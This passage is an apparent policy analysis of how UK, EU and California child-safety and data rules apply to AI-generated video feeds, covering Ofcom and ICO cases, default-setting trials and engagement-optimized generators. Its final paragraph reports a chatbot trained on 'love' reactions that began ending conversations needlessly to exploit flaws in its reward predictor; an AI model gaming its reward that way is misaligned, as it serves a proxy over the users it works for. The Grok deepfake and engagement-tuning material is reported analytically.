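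The rule on pornography is the only part of the Act that clearly covers a clip a company makes for a single viewer. Any service that can generate pornographic images or video must use highly effective age checks, whether or not its users can share anything. The rule protects children from one kind of content but does not address how long they watch.

### Ofcom's investigations of X and Novi

Ofcom has tested these boundaries in two investigations that it opened in January 2026. It announced the better-known one, a formal investigation into X, on January 12, after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot's account on X to create and share sexualized deepfakes of real people, including children (Ofcom, 2026). Three days later, Ofcom reported X's statement that it had stopped the account from making intimate images of people.

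Grok also has a standalone service, provided by X's sister company xAI. Ofcom concluded in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. It left open whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Ofcom therefore had power over Grok's images when they appeared on X, where other users could see them, but very little when Grok answered one person in its own app. A company that moved from a shared generated feed to a per-viewer feed would reduce Ofcom's power over it in the same way.

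Ofcom then spent most of the year gathering evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, Ofcom's researchers ran a behavioral audit of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found that accounts whose holders had not proved they were adults could still, under specific conditions, reach pornography behind X's age gate, and that X fixed this. Ofcom set aside the duties on children's safety and children's risk assessments without making findings on them, and it may return to them. The investigation remains open, and any fine could reach £18 million or 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

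A final decision could help settle who posts a generated image. On X, a user tags Grok's account in a public post and the account replies with the picture. The picture could count as user-generated content under section 55, because the user applied an automated tool to make it. It could also count as posted by a chatbot account under the same ownership as X, in which case Winston Taylor's argument would exclude it. Ofcom has proceeded on the basis that people used Grok to create and share the images. If that view holds, it would probably also cover an operator's account that makes clips at users' request, but not one that posts clips no user requested.

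The other investigation concerns Novi, which runs an AI companion site called Joi.com. Ofcom (2026) put its audience at nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, with between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom is concerned that Novi may not have used effective age checks to keep children from pornography, and that it may not have carried out and recorded the required assessment of whether children are likely to use the site (*Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance*, 2026). The case was still open in June.

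Ofcom brought the Novi case under the provisions for user-to-user services, not the separate part of the Act for companies that publish pornography themselves. This suggests Ofcom sees Joi.com as a place where users can encounter each other's content. Neither investigation concerns feed design, so a company planning a generated feed can learn from them when Ofcom has jurisdiction, but little about what Ofcom would expect of a feed under its jurisdiction.

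### The EU's definition of an online platform

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok on January 26. The EU's Digital Services Act raises the same problem as the UK Act, because its rules on manipulative interfaces, recommender transparency and the protection of minors apply to "online platforms." An online platform is a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at the request of the user who provided it. A feed of generated clips that users share fits this definition. A standalone feed of clips from the operator's own model probably does not, because the operator is not hosting anything for a user. Adding comments under the clips might not change that, since the EU Act disregards a minor feature that is purely ancillary to another service. The operator of a per-viewer feed has an additional defense, because it does not show the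 clips to the public. Generated clips inside a very large platform such as Instagram are treated differently. The largest platforms must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design and functioning of their service, including its algorithmic systems, and that duty is not confined to what users post.

### What the Children's Code covers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation of X and xAI on the same day that Ofcom explained why it could not pursue xAI over illegal images. The ICO is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and deploying Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images made from people's data. It could include xAI because data protection law applies to whoever decides how to use personal data, even if no user shows anything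 to another.

The ICO's Children's Code works in the same way. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026), the decision against Imgur's owner, sets out the code's legal basis. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Commissioner to write a code for "information society services" that children are likely to access, whether or not the services are aimed at children. Broadly, these are commercial services that people request and receive online, including those funded by advertising. The definition doesn't depend on who makes the content.

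All three products therefore come under the Code if children are likely to use them and the operator processes personal data, which it almost certainly does. A shared generated feed holds accounts, posts and viewing histories. A per-viewer feed needs a history or other data about the viewer to make anything. Even an operator-made feed that plays the same clips to everyone in the same order, which SB 976 does not cover, will usually record an account or device identifier. The Code would then apply, but it would not restrict the feed much because the feed uses so little data.

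A company does not break the law merely by departing from one of the Code's 15 standards. However, the ICO uses the Code to judge whether companies comply with the UK GDPR, the general data protection law it enforces. In Imgur's case, the Commissioner reasoned that failing to meet the standards would suggest that the owner could not demonstrate compliance with that law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts more of this into statute. It requires services that children are likely to access to take account of children's need for greater protection when they design how they use data.

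### Detrimental use of data

The Code's standard on detrimental use prohibits companies from using children's data in ways that have been shown to harm their wellbeing, or that go against industry codes, other regulation or government advice. The guidance discusses features that keep people online, including reward loops, continuous scrolling and autoplay. Companies should avoid using personal data to extend a child's session automatically, let the child actively choose to continue, and make it easy to take a break.

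The standard affects a shared generated feed much as it affects TikTok. The operator should not use a 13-year-old's viewing history to start one clip after another. A child's prompts are also personal data, so the operator should be equally careful about using last week's prompts to draw the child back.

An operator-made feed adds a stage before ranking, in which the company uses viewing figures to decide what to generate next. If staff learn from thousands of children's sessions that clips with unresolved endings hold attention, and order more of them, they have used children's data to keep children watching longer. The company could argue that it based this decision on anonymous totals, which are no longer personal data, but that argument would not cover the collection and analysis that produced the totals.

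The standard is most useful for feeds generated for each viewer, because it covers what a company does with data in both the feed and its content. A company could avoid part of EPIC's model code by building whatever holds a viewer's attention into the clip itself, but that would not help under the Children's Code. A model that uses a child's history to choose a face, a pace or a cliffhanger that will keep the child watching is using the child's data to extend the session, as a ranking system would.

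The weak point is proof, because the ICO would have to show that the use is known to be detrimental or conflicts with official advice, and research on generated feeds is only beginning. When the ICO wrote the Code, the government had no formal position on features that prolong use, so the ICO relied on a precautionary recommendation from the UK's Chief Medical Officers. The government has since taken a position in restrictions that it laid before Parliament in December 2026, and now names infinite feeds and recommender algorithms among the features that justify keeping under-16s off social media. The ICO could cite this as government advice against using a child's data to power an endless feed of any kind, although a company would reply that the government meant only platforms that carry other users' content.

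### Nudge techniques

The standard on nudge techniques prohibits design that leads children to hand over unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. It is not a general ban on encouraging them to keep watching.

In a shared generated feed, the obvious risk is that the operator urges children to upload their own faces or family photographs for better clips. The operator can offer a tool like Sora's cameos or the picture animation in Vibes, but under the standard it should not make "add your face" a large bright button and hide the option to decline. In an operator-made feed, the operator has less reason to ask children for anything, so the most likely breach is a prompt to turn on personalization.

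In a per-viewer feed, the nudge could come from the content. A character in a generated clip could ask a child what is making them sad today, or suggest switching on the camera, and the system could use the response in the next clip. No designer would have put that request in the interface, and the model might never generate it for another child. The standard still applies, since the company chose a system that can generate such requests. But the ICO would find them much harder to detect than a misleading button, because each child sees different clips and the company may not keep them.

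The Code's data minimization standard limits collection to what a company needs for the parts of a service that a child is actively and knowingly using. The operator of a per-viewer feed could also argue that all data is necessary, because the service is personalization and more data makes it better. But a child who swipes through funny clips is knowingly using a video feed, and is probably not knowingly helping to build a record of their moods. Separate standards make high privacy the default and keep profiling off unless there is a compelling reason for it.

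### What the ICO has punished

The ICO's three large cases on children's data suggest how far it is from enforcing these standards against a feed.

| Company | What the ICO found | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Used under-13s' data without parental consent; did not explain its data use clearly enough | £12.7 million, April 2023 | On appeal; tribunals have ruled only on a preliminary issue |
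| MediaLab, owner of Imgur | No age checks; used under-13s' data without parental consent; no data protection impact assessment | £247,590, February 2026 | MediaLab accepted the provisional findings |
| Reddit | No robust age checks; no lawful basis for using under-13s' data; no data protection impact assessment | £14.47 million, early 2026 | Reddit said it would appeal |

The Reddit findings come from SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children’s privacy failures* (2026). AJ Bell's *UK data watchdog fines Reddit PS14 million over child user protection* reported that the fine is the ICO's largest over children's privacy and that Reddit planned to appeal.

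Campaigners welcomed the Imgur decision as a landmark, including the 5Rights Foundation in *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children’s Code*. Legally, the ICO imposed the fine for breaches of the UK GDPR, with £165,375 for the unlawful use of under-13s' data and £82,215 for the missing assessment. It had proposed a £393,000 fine in September 2025. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Imgur blocked UK users later that month, and that the ICO called this a commercial decision. MediaLab has promised age checks and an assessment focused on children if the site returns to the UK.

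In describing the harm to children, the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children’s privacy failures* (2026) notes that personal information often drives what children see online, and that without age checks children risked seeing violent and sexual images and content on eating disorders. But the ICO did not find that the way Imgur ranked images broke the law. Its investigation of TikTok concerns recommendations more directly. According to Digital Policy Alert, the ICO opened it in March 2025 to examine how the company uses the data of 13-to-17-year-olds to recommend videos to them.

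All the grounds in the table could apply to a generated feed. An operator that doesn't check ages and relies on consent to process users' data breaks the law as soon as it profiles a nine-year-old, whether it then retrieves a video or generates one. These breaches are also easier to prove, because the ICO need only show that the company had no age check or had written no assessment, and does not have to show how the feed affected the children who used it.

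Even so, the TikTok fine was still in dispute more than three years later. TikTok argued that it had processed users' data for artistic purposes, which would have required the ICO to get a court's permission before fining it. In the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), three judges rejected this argument. An expert in the philosophy of art had reviewed the hundred most-viewed videos and considered just under half to be art, but the judges found this irrelevant. TikTok's software predicted what each user would engage with and was "indifferent to" whether a video was artistic, so the processing could not have an artistic purpose. They sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal.

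Operators of generated feeds may try the artistic-purposes argument again with better facts. Slaughter and May, a law firm, reads the ruling as confirming that the protection is meant for those who create and publish artistic material, not for platforms that distribute it. The company behind a per-viewer feed does create the clips, using the viewer's data. Under the ruling, a company can have other purposes besides artistic ones, and a profit motive does not count against it. But the judges also held that the purpose of automated processing depends on what a system can do and what people have programmed it to do. If the company's engineers train the model to maximize the probability that viewers finish a video, the company is in much the same position as TikTok. If they also instruct it to make clips that are funny or beautiful, the claim becomes more plausible. A successful claim would not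 give the company immunity, but it would add a procedural hurdle for the ICO and slow enforcement further.

### The reforms of 2026

Ofcom had pointed out that only government and Parliament could extend its powers, and in 2026 both took steps to do so. The Crime and Policing Act, passed in May, allows the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Lawyers at Winston Taylor report that the power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, regardless of how much of its content is AI-generated. That includes per-viewer feeds and shared generated feeds. It might not include an operator-made feed if the company generates its clips elsewhere and the app only plays them. The Secretary of State must report on progress by December 31, 2026.

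This power could close the gap that Ofcom encountered with xAI, but it covers illegal material and the use of AI services to commit serious offences. Ministers could not use it against a stream of lawful clips that a child finds hard to stop watching.

The social media reform deals with that problem more directly. On June 15, ministers announced a social media ban for under-16s, after a consultation in which nine in ten parents supported one, according to the culture department's *Fact sheet* (DCMS, 2026). *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that morning that the government was also expected to restrict AI chatbots. The fact sheet has sections on protecting children from chatbots and on mandatory breaks.

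The government laid the regulations before Parliament on December 8. From May 26, 2027, the services they cover must use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s off their platforms. According to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026), a platform is covered if users can view content from other users and it also has either an infinite feed or persuasive features, such as visible likes, disappearing stories or recommender algorithms, together with prominent ways for users to interact. Ofcom will publish the list of services in May. The government expects it to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Discord and Pinterest, among others.

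Vibes appears to meet the test because it has a feed and other users' content. Pocket also appears to meet it if its feed of games is endless. The government did not name either. An operator-made feed with no user posts does not meet the test, which requires other users' content. Neither does a per-viewer feed, even if it is endless and adapts to every swipe. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, defended the ban as protecting children from platforms "where they are hooked on an endless stream of content". That description fits a per-viewer feed at least as well as it fits TikTok. An under-16 who loses a TikTok account in May could lawfully open one on a service that generates all its own content, unless ministers or Ofcom find another basis for preventing it.

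Further regulations, due by May 2027, may depend less on who made the content. Those on livestreaming and contact with strangers will apply to all services with these functions unless a company satisfies the government that it can manage those functions safely. The government also intends to turn autoplay off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could choose to turn it back on. It has not yet defined which services this will cover. If it takes the same approach as it has to livestreaming, the autoplay rule would apply to all three kinds of generated feed.

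## Default settings when content is made on demand

A default duty requires a company to preselect a protective setting, which the user or a parent can usually change later. Some of these duties concern privacy settings, such as who can message a child. Some keep profiling off, so that software does not use a child's history to choose what the child sees. Others limit how long a child can use a service or when the service can send notifications.

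Privacy settings and time limits work on generated feeds much as they do on TikTok. Turning profiling off by default is harder, because the company has to show the child something else. A recommender feed can show posts in date order or only from accounts the child follows, but a feed generated for each viewer has neither option.

### The default rules

Under separate standards in the UK's Children's Code, a child's privacy settings must start at high privacy and any option that relies on profiling must start switched off. A company can depart from either standard if it demonstrates a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. It does not have to offer a switch for data it needs to run the core service.

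California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act copied both ideas. After the March 2026 appeal ruling, the high-privacy default could take effect, but the limit on profiling by default stayed blocked (Marmor, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*). Legislators have since replaced the Act with AB 2246. Newsom signed it on September 10, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Orrick, a law firm that tracks state laws on children's safety.

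AB 2246 requires businesses to set all of a child's default privacy settings to "a high level of privacy" (CalMatters, 2026). It also prohibits profiling a child by default unless the business has appropriate safeguards and the profiling is necessary either to provide the service or feature with which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged" or to improve the child's safety, privacy or education. Profiling includes any automated use of personal information to predict a person's interests or behavior, so it covers a model that estimates whether a child will finish a video.

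The California Legislature's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act* (SB 976, 2024) bans showing minors addictive feeds without consent and also requires controls for parents. By default, the operator must limit a child to an hour of addictive feeds a day, though a parent can change this setting. Another control lets a parent decide what the child sees on opening the service. If the parent uses it, the operator may not select media for that first feed using information that the child provided or that is associated with the child or the child's device, except the child's age or status as a minor.

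Unlike the one-hour limit, this second control does not have to be on by default. It is mainly useful to a parent who has agreed to an addictive feed but does not want the app to open on it.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This is weaker than a default duty because platforms may preselect the profiled version. The rule has applied since 2023, and few people have chosen the alternative, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care law would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose between an algorithmic default feed and one from friends and creators they follow, according to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice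 to opt out of algorithms* (2026). According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, only people over 16 would get this choice, since Australia already bars younger children from social media accounts.

### Privacy settings

Privacy settings mostly protect a child from other people. Ofcom's codes on illegal content, for example, require services to keep children out of "suggested friends" lists, stop strangers from messaging them and switch off automatic location sharing. A shared generated feed such as Vibes has profiles and followers, so rules like these apply to it unchanged. The operator would also need a default for a child's likeness. If an app lets friends put each other into clips, a high-privacy setting should mean nobody can use a child's face until the child agrees.

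A per-viewer feed has no other users, so these settings have almost no effect. The privacy risk comes from the company, which may keep what a child types or use the child's pictures to train its next model. AB 2246 does not define "a high level of privacy", and a company could argue that the phrase only covers who else can see the data. That argument is weaker under the Children's Code, which says that a company's use of data to personalize a service should also be off until the child turns it on.

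### What each feed can fall back on

When an operator turns profiling off in a shared generated feed, it can show the newest clips first, but the result may not be very good. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that chronological feeds fill up with content from companies, brands and publishers because date order favors whoever posts most. The problem could be worse where anyone can make a clip by typing a sentence, since one account could post hundreds a day. An operator could limit the number of clips from each account without using data about the viewer.

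An operator-made feed has a pool of clips but no real authors to follow, and sorting the clips by date means little because the company decides what to release and when. The obvious fallback is to show everyone the same clips in the same order, as a television channel does.

In a per-viewer feed, the viewer's history determines what the model makes. Without it, the company needs another basis for its prompts. SB 976 is a good test of the alternatives because its rule on the opening feed is so strictly worded. A standalone per-viewer feed normally falls outside the law because users do not generate or share its clips. But an app that also has a ranked feed of users' clips comes under SB 976 if that ranked feed is a significant part of the service. The rule on the opening feed refers only to "pieces of media", whoever made them, so it would apply to the per-viewer tab if the app opened there.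 Assuming that a court treats generating a clip for someone as selecting it, the company has at least three options for a 14-year-old whose parent has used this control.

Showing all minors the same clips meets the rule, because the company may use a child's age or status as a minor. It could also run one stream for 14-year-olds and another for 17-year-olds. The tab would then be an operator-made feed, which costs less to run and lets staff check clips in advance. But the company could still tune the feed to whatever holds the attention of 14-year-olds as a group, since the rule restricts information about the individual child and not totals for an age group.

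**Making clips only from a typed request** is probably the easiest option for a child to understand, but it fits poorly with a literal reading of SB 976's rule on the opening feed, because a prompt is "information provided by the user". The law's definition of an addictive feed has exceptions for search terms and express requests, but the rule on the opening feed does not repeat them. Read strictly, the rule would even exclude a feed of accounts the child follows. It is being challenged in court as vague.

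The company can reasonably answer that the rule covers only the feed a child sees "when entering" the service. An app could open on an empty text box, and whatever the child asked for would come later. But the same reading would let a company show one neutral clip and start personalizing from the first swipe. A court could avoid this by treating a typed request as a move to a different part of the service and a swipe as a continuation of the opening feed. That distinction fits the rule's purpose, though the statute does not draw it.

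Typed requests would do better under the other laws. Making a video of a corgi surfing because a child typed "a corgi surfing" does not evaluate the child's personality or predict the child's interests, so it is probably not profiling under AB 2246 or Article 38. It would become profiling if the company also analyzed a month of requests to work out what the child likes. The main drawback is practical, because a child who has to think of something to watch before anything appears is no longer using a feed in the ordinary sense.

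Random clips also satisfy SB 976, because random selection uses no information about the child. A random sample of uploaded posts reflects what people have chosen to upload. A model has no such stock to draw from, so the company must write a list of subjects and styles or let the model's training determine them. It could draw at random from a thousand prompts that had held teenagers' attention best in tests, and the feed would still satisfy SB 976. The company also can't check random clips in advance, as it could with a common stream, unless it generates them beforehand.

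A feed that adapts only to the current day's swipes and then deletes them might not meet the definition of an addictive feed. It would still break the rule on the opening feed, because a swipe is information from the child whether or not the company keeps it.

### Whether profiling is "necessary"

These alternatives matter most for AB 2246, which allows profiling by default if it is necessary for the feature the child is using. TikTok would struggle to argue that it needs profiling to show short videos, since it could show them in date order. But the operator of a per-viewer feed could reuse its argument under the Children's Code that personalization is the service, so profiling is necessary by definition. Products that depend more on a child's data would therefore have a stronger case for an exemption.

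The best reply is that the feature is a stream of short videos, which the operator could supply from a common pool. This seems right, but it depends on how broadly a court describes the feature, and AB 2246 gives no guidance on that. AB 2246's condition that the child be "actively and knowingly engaged" with the feature also counts against the operator, as does similar wording in the Code.

An earlier draft would have avoided the question. The April text prohibited profiling a child by default, with no exceptions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026). The exception for necessary profiling was restored before the legislature passed the bill.

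### Limits on time and notifications

Time limits need no fallback. To enforce one, an operator has to identify the user, track viewing time and stop the app when the hour is up, whether a person filmed the clips or a model generated them. Notification limits depend on when a message is sent. SB 976 prohibits notifications to minors from midnight to 6 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between September and May, unless a parent consents. A model could write a message about a cliffhanger in a child's own feed, which might be harder to ignore than a standard alert, but the operator still could not send it at 2 a.m. without that consent.

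Default settings would work the same way on generated feeds, but the law's wording does not always cover them. SB 976's one-hour limit applies to "any addictive feed", so a child who has used up the hour on other people's clips could switch to a tab of clips generated for each viewer in the same app and continue. Time spent prompting a model to make clips would probably not count either, because a creation tool is not a feed. A separate control that shuts children out of the whole service from midnight to 6 a.m. by default would cover both. But a federal court blocked that control and the notification limits in December 2024, and Orrick still listed them as blocked in November 2026.

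California's law on companion chatbots already applies a time-based default to generated content. By default, the operator must remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break, according to Inside Privacy's *California enacts new privacy laws*. A second chatbot law, signed in September 2026, will impose time limits for minors, DanvilleSanRamon reports. Neither law is likely to cover a feed of silent clips, because a companion chatbot must be able to converse and sustain a relationship. A feed might qualify if its main character talked with the viewer and remembered past conversations.

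Children may also lose less from time limits on a per-viewer feed. In the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots*, young people reported better sleep, mood and concentration when they used social media less, but some missed contact with friends, particularly group chats on Snapchat. A feed that nobody else can see has no group chats, so limiting it would not cut off that contact. These findings are participants' own accounts, and the pilots did not involve generated feeds.

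### Evidence that defaults change behavior

In several randomised trials on mock social media platforms, Ofcom found that preselecting an option changes what people choose. Its *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes the newest trial and summarises earlier ones. The 2025 results for children come from its *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), and the figure for adults who saw no preselected option comes from Ofcom's summary of its research.

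| Setting tested | Participants | What differed between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing or skipping videos | 2,800 adults | Whether videos played or skipped automatically | Significantly more people avoided harmful videos when these skipped automatically |
| Sensitive content, at sign-up | 3,500 adults | Which option was preselected | 15% chose less sensitive content when "all content" was preselected, 24% when nothing was, and 42% when the safer option was |
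| Harmful content, at sign-up | 2,403 children aged 13 to 17 | Whether the safer option was preselected | 69% ended up with the safer option when it was preselected, and 51% when it was not |
| Location, contacts and direct messages | 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 | Explanations and extra steps before a change | 92% of those who opened the settings kept every protective default |

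The 92 percent figure is the highest, but it is weaker evidence for defaults than the two sign-up trials. Participants scrolled through a mock feed, and after the sixth post a pop-up invited them to review their settings, which about three-quarters did. Every group started with all the protective settings on, so the trial measured how many people kept them but not what effect the defaults had. Ofcom also points out that the mock platform had no messaging, so people lost nothing by leaving the message settings alone. Warnings and confirmation steps made no detectable difference, partly because so few people changed anything.

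Keeping a default does not show that someone agrees with it. Among 13-to-15-year-olds who changed nothing, only 47 percent understood what the settings did, compared with 61 percent of those who changed at least one. Many children will keep settings they do not understand, which is a reason to preselect the protective option.

Children were more likely to override the default that restricted content, and almost a third of them did. In the 2025 trial, the most common reason for not using the restriction was wanting to see what was on the platform (56 percent). Other reasons included knowing they could change the setting later (41 percent) and not wanting to miss content their friends might see (32 percent). The last reason would hardly apply to a feed generated separately for each viewer, because friends never see the same clips. But switching profiling off would remove most of what such a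 feed offers, so children could be more tempted to switch it back on than they were to override any default Ofcom tested. None of the four trials tested a profiling default.

The best available indication of how much profiling matters to a company comes from Mosseri, who argued at the September briefing that Instagram users who switch off recommendations have a worse experience, that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent, and that satisfaction drops sharply. The 50 percent is an upper figure, and it comes from a company arguing against a proposed law. The Next Web notes that Mosseri gave no figures for wellbeing or regret, which would show whether people were worse off. But the size of the drop suggests that companies have a strong commercial reason to get users to turn profiling back on.

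A company with a per-viewer feed would be well placed to make the unprofiled version worse, for example by making it repetitive or slow, because it would design that version itself. SB 976 prohibits operators from degrading a service because a family uses its protections, beyond what the law itself requires. With a recommender feed, a regulator can compare the fallback to the same posts in date order, but there is no equally obvious standard for how good a stream of clips made without a child's data should be.

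### When the setting is mandatory

A protective default stops protecting children if they, or in some cases their parents, change it, and an opt-out helps only those who find it. Stanciuc (2026), in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, contrasts Article 38 and the Australian proposal with AB 1709, which makes the protective setting compulsory for children under 16.

Many children seem willing to accept this kind of rule, at least for contact settings. In Ofcom's 2026 survey, 72 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds supported settings that under-18s could not turn off, as did 64 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. More of the older group, 72 percent, supported defaults they could change.

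EFF argues that AB 1709 still amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s. The argument is unconvincing for Vibes, because Meta could show a 14-year-old the same clips in date order. It would be stronger against a compulsory ban on profiling in per-viewer feeds, where a company would have to replace the product with one of the alternatives above or turn children away.

AB 1709 reaches a per-viewer feed mainly through its autoplay rule, which does not stop the model from using the child's history. That rule also depends on the company knowing the child's age. According to Orrick, AB 1709 relies first on an age signal from the device, based on the birth date or age someone entered during setup. A child whose device has the wrong birth date could still get autoplay and a personalized feed.

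## Features built to maximize engagement

An engagement-maximizing feature is any part of a service that its operator designs or tunes to increase use. Companies usually measure use by watch time, return visits, or reactions such as likes. Autoplay, endless scroll and notifications are interface features because they control how and when items reach the viewer. Item optimization means shaping the clip itself, through its subject, pace or ending, so that people keep watching.

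Rules on interface features work for generated feeds almost unchanged, but they mostly don't cover the optimization of individual items. California lawmakers have tried two broader standards that could have covered it. They cut one from AB 1709 before passing the bill, and a federal appeals court kept the other blocked in March 2026 because it was too vague.

### Why interface rules carry over and item optimization escapes

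A rule against autoplay doesn't depend on what a video shows or who made it. An inspector can open the app, let a clip finish and see whether another one starts. The company can comply without changing any clips. A rule that makes a page end after 20 items works the same way. If a law covers the service, these rules apply equally well to clips that people filmed and clips that a model generated.

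The trouble is that a clip can do some of the work the interface feature used to do. Suppose that after each clip a viewer goes on to another one with probability $p$. The average session then lasts

$$\frac{1}{1-p} \text{ clips.}$$

In a hypothetical example, viewers under autoplay continue to another clip 95 percent of the time, so the average session is 20 clips. If a law requires them to tap to continue and they do so 90 percent of the time, the average falls to 10. If the company then gives its clips unresolved endings, and viewers tap 95 percent of the time to see what happens, the average returns to 20 even though the company is complying with the law.

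Uploaders use cliffhangers too, and legislators have mostly not regulated the practice. But an uploader cannot see what each viewer watched last week and remake the video to suit that viewer. In a generated feed, the same company holds the viewing data, makes the clips and earns money from longer sessions.

Limits on personal data only partly address features built to maximize engagement, because an operator can train its model on the viewing habits of millions of people. The model can then make absorbing clips for a child the operator knows nothing about.

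### Ranking a pool and searching with a generator

For a user $u$, a recommender has a pool $P$ of posts and a function $V(u,i)$, which predicts how much engagement post $i$ will get from that user. It shows the post with the highest prediction:

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in P} V(u,i)$$

A generator $G$ turns settings $z$ into a clip $G(z)$. The settings can include a written prompt, a style, a length and a random starting point. The operator can apply the same prediction function to the generator's output and search over the settings:

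$$z^* = \arg\max_{z \in Z} V(u,G(z))$$

The pool $P$ contains only what people have uploaded, while the set of possible settings $Z$ is practically unlimited. But scoring an existing post is cheap, and scoring a generated clip usually means making it first, so an operator can try only a few settings for each viewer. It may do better to train the model, which means adjusting the model's internal parameters $\theta$ so that its average clip scores higher:

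$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[V(u,G_{\theta}(z))\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over viewers and settings. The company pays for the training once, and every later clip benefits.

Both methods rely on $V$, which is only a prediction. A recommender's errors concern posts that somebody chose to make, but a generator can produce clips unlike anything in the data behind the prediction. Some of these clips will score highly only because the prediction is wrong, so an operator that searches too hard for high scores may end up with odd clips that people don't watch.

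### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that, for one viewer, the scores of posts are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 1,000,000 posts available to a recommender will score, on average, about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. If a model generates 10 clips whose scores follow the same distribution, the best of them will average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The recommender does much better because it has far more items to choose from.

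Generating clips is more effective than recommending posts only if the average clip suits the viewer much better than the average post does. The table shows how much better it must be if the software generates 10 clips and shows the best one.

| What the recommender shows | Score | Lead the average generated clip needs | Share of posts the average clip must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000,000 posts | 4.86 | 3.32 | 99.95% |
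| 100th best of 1,000,000, for a viewer who has seen the top 99 | 3.72 | 2.18 | 98.5% |
| Best of 10 posts | 1.54 | 0 | 50% |

Generating more candidate clips improves the best one only slowly. The best of 100 clips scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, about one more than the best of 10, at ten times the cost. Better targeting helps more, and a company can achieve it by training the model or giving it the viewer's history.

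Real recommenders have a smaller advantage than the first row suggests, partly because their predictions are imperfect. If predicted and actual engagement have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the post with the highest prediction gains only half as much. The lead the generator needs then falls from 3.32 to 1.66, so its average clip must beat about 95 percent of posts. Posts also resemble one another, so choosing from a million of them gains less than choosing from a million independent draws. The second row suggests that generation would appeal most to companies with heavy users, who exhaust the posts that suit them best.

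The third row is close to the situation in advertising. Xu and Feng (2026) note in *NextAds* that most personalized video advertising systems choose from a small set of professionally made ads. With so few ads to choose from, a generator can match these systems even if its ads are no better on average. That may be one reason much of the published work on training generators with engagement data concerns ads.

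### Generators that companies have trained on engagement

The closest thing to a per-viewer video feed comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each video two sets of codes, one for its content and one for its style, rhythm and atmosphere. Like other generative recommenders, it predicts the codes of the video that a user would like next. It then turns those codes into a shot-by-shot script instead of fetching an existing post, and software agents make the visuals, sound and effects. Training mainly optimizes for user feedback, with video quality and a match with the user's interests as constraints.

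Kuaishou tested the system on ads, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users. It raised ad revenue by up to 1.87 percent compared with a strong recommender, a small gain but a valuable one at this scale. To save money, the system stores videos under their codes for reuse, so it is closer to an operator-made feed with very small audiences than to one where each clip has a single viewer. It also works without product information, so the same method could make ordinary entertainment clips.

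Engineers have trained image and text generators in similar ways. For *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026), researchers paired ad images for the same product that had clearly different click rates, and taught a model to suggest edits to the image with the lower rate. They then published the edited images and used the clicks to build 68,704 preference pairs for further training. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a large randomized test in which a model trained on ad performance significantly raised advertisers' click-through rates. Advertisers who had the new model also created about three more text variations each, but the test detected no increase in the number of ads they created.

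*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes the search over settings $z$ almost literally. One of its prompts instructs a language model to edit a text to maximize a chosen engagement metric, and gives it the best version so far, along with critiques drawn from past results. In a simulation, a testing method that moved readers toward the more successful versions eventually beat the best human-written text, while one that divided readers evenly stayed near the human average.

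Chatbots have produced the largest reported gains. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers refined the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. They ran seven-day randomized tests on the eight versions released publicly, and seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 percent on the company's measure of breadth and 19.4 percent on its measure of depth. Most of the training signal came from paid annotators, who ranked responses partly by how engaging they were. The engineers also used predictions of whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. They report that letting the characters generate images contributed significantly to engagement.

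*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested a model trained to earn "love" reactions from chatbot users. A moderate version raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7 percent and a more aggressive version by 28 percent. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, exploiting errors in the prediction it was trained to maximize.

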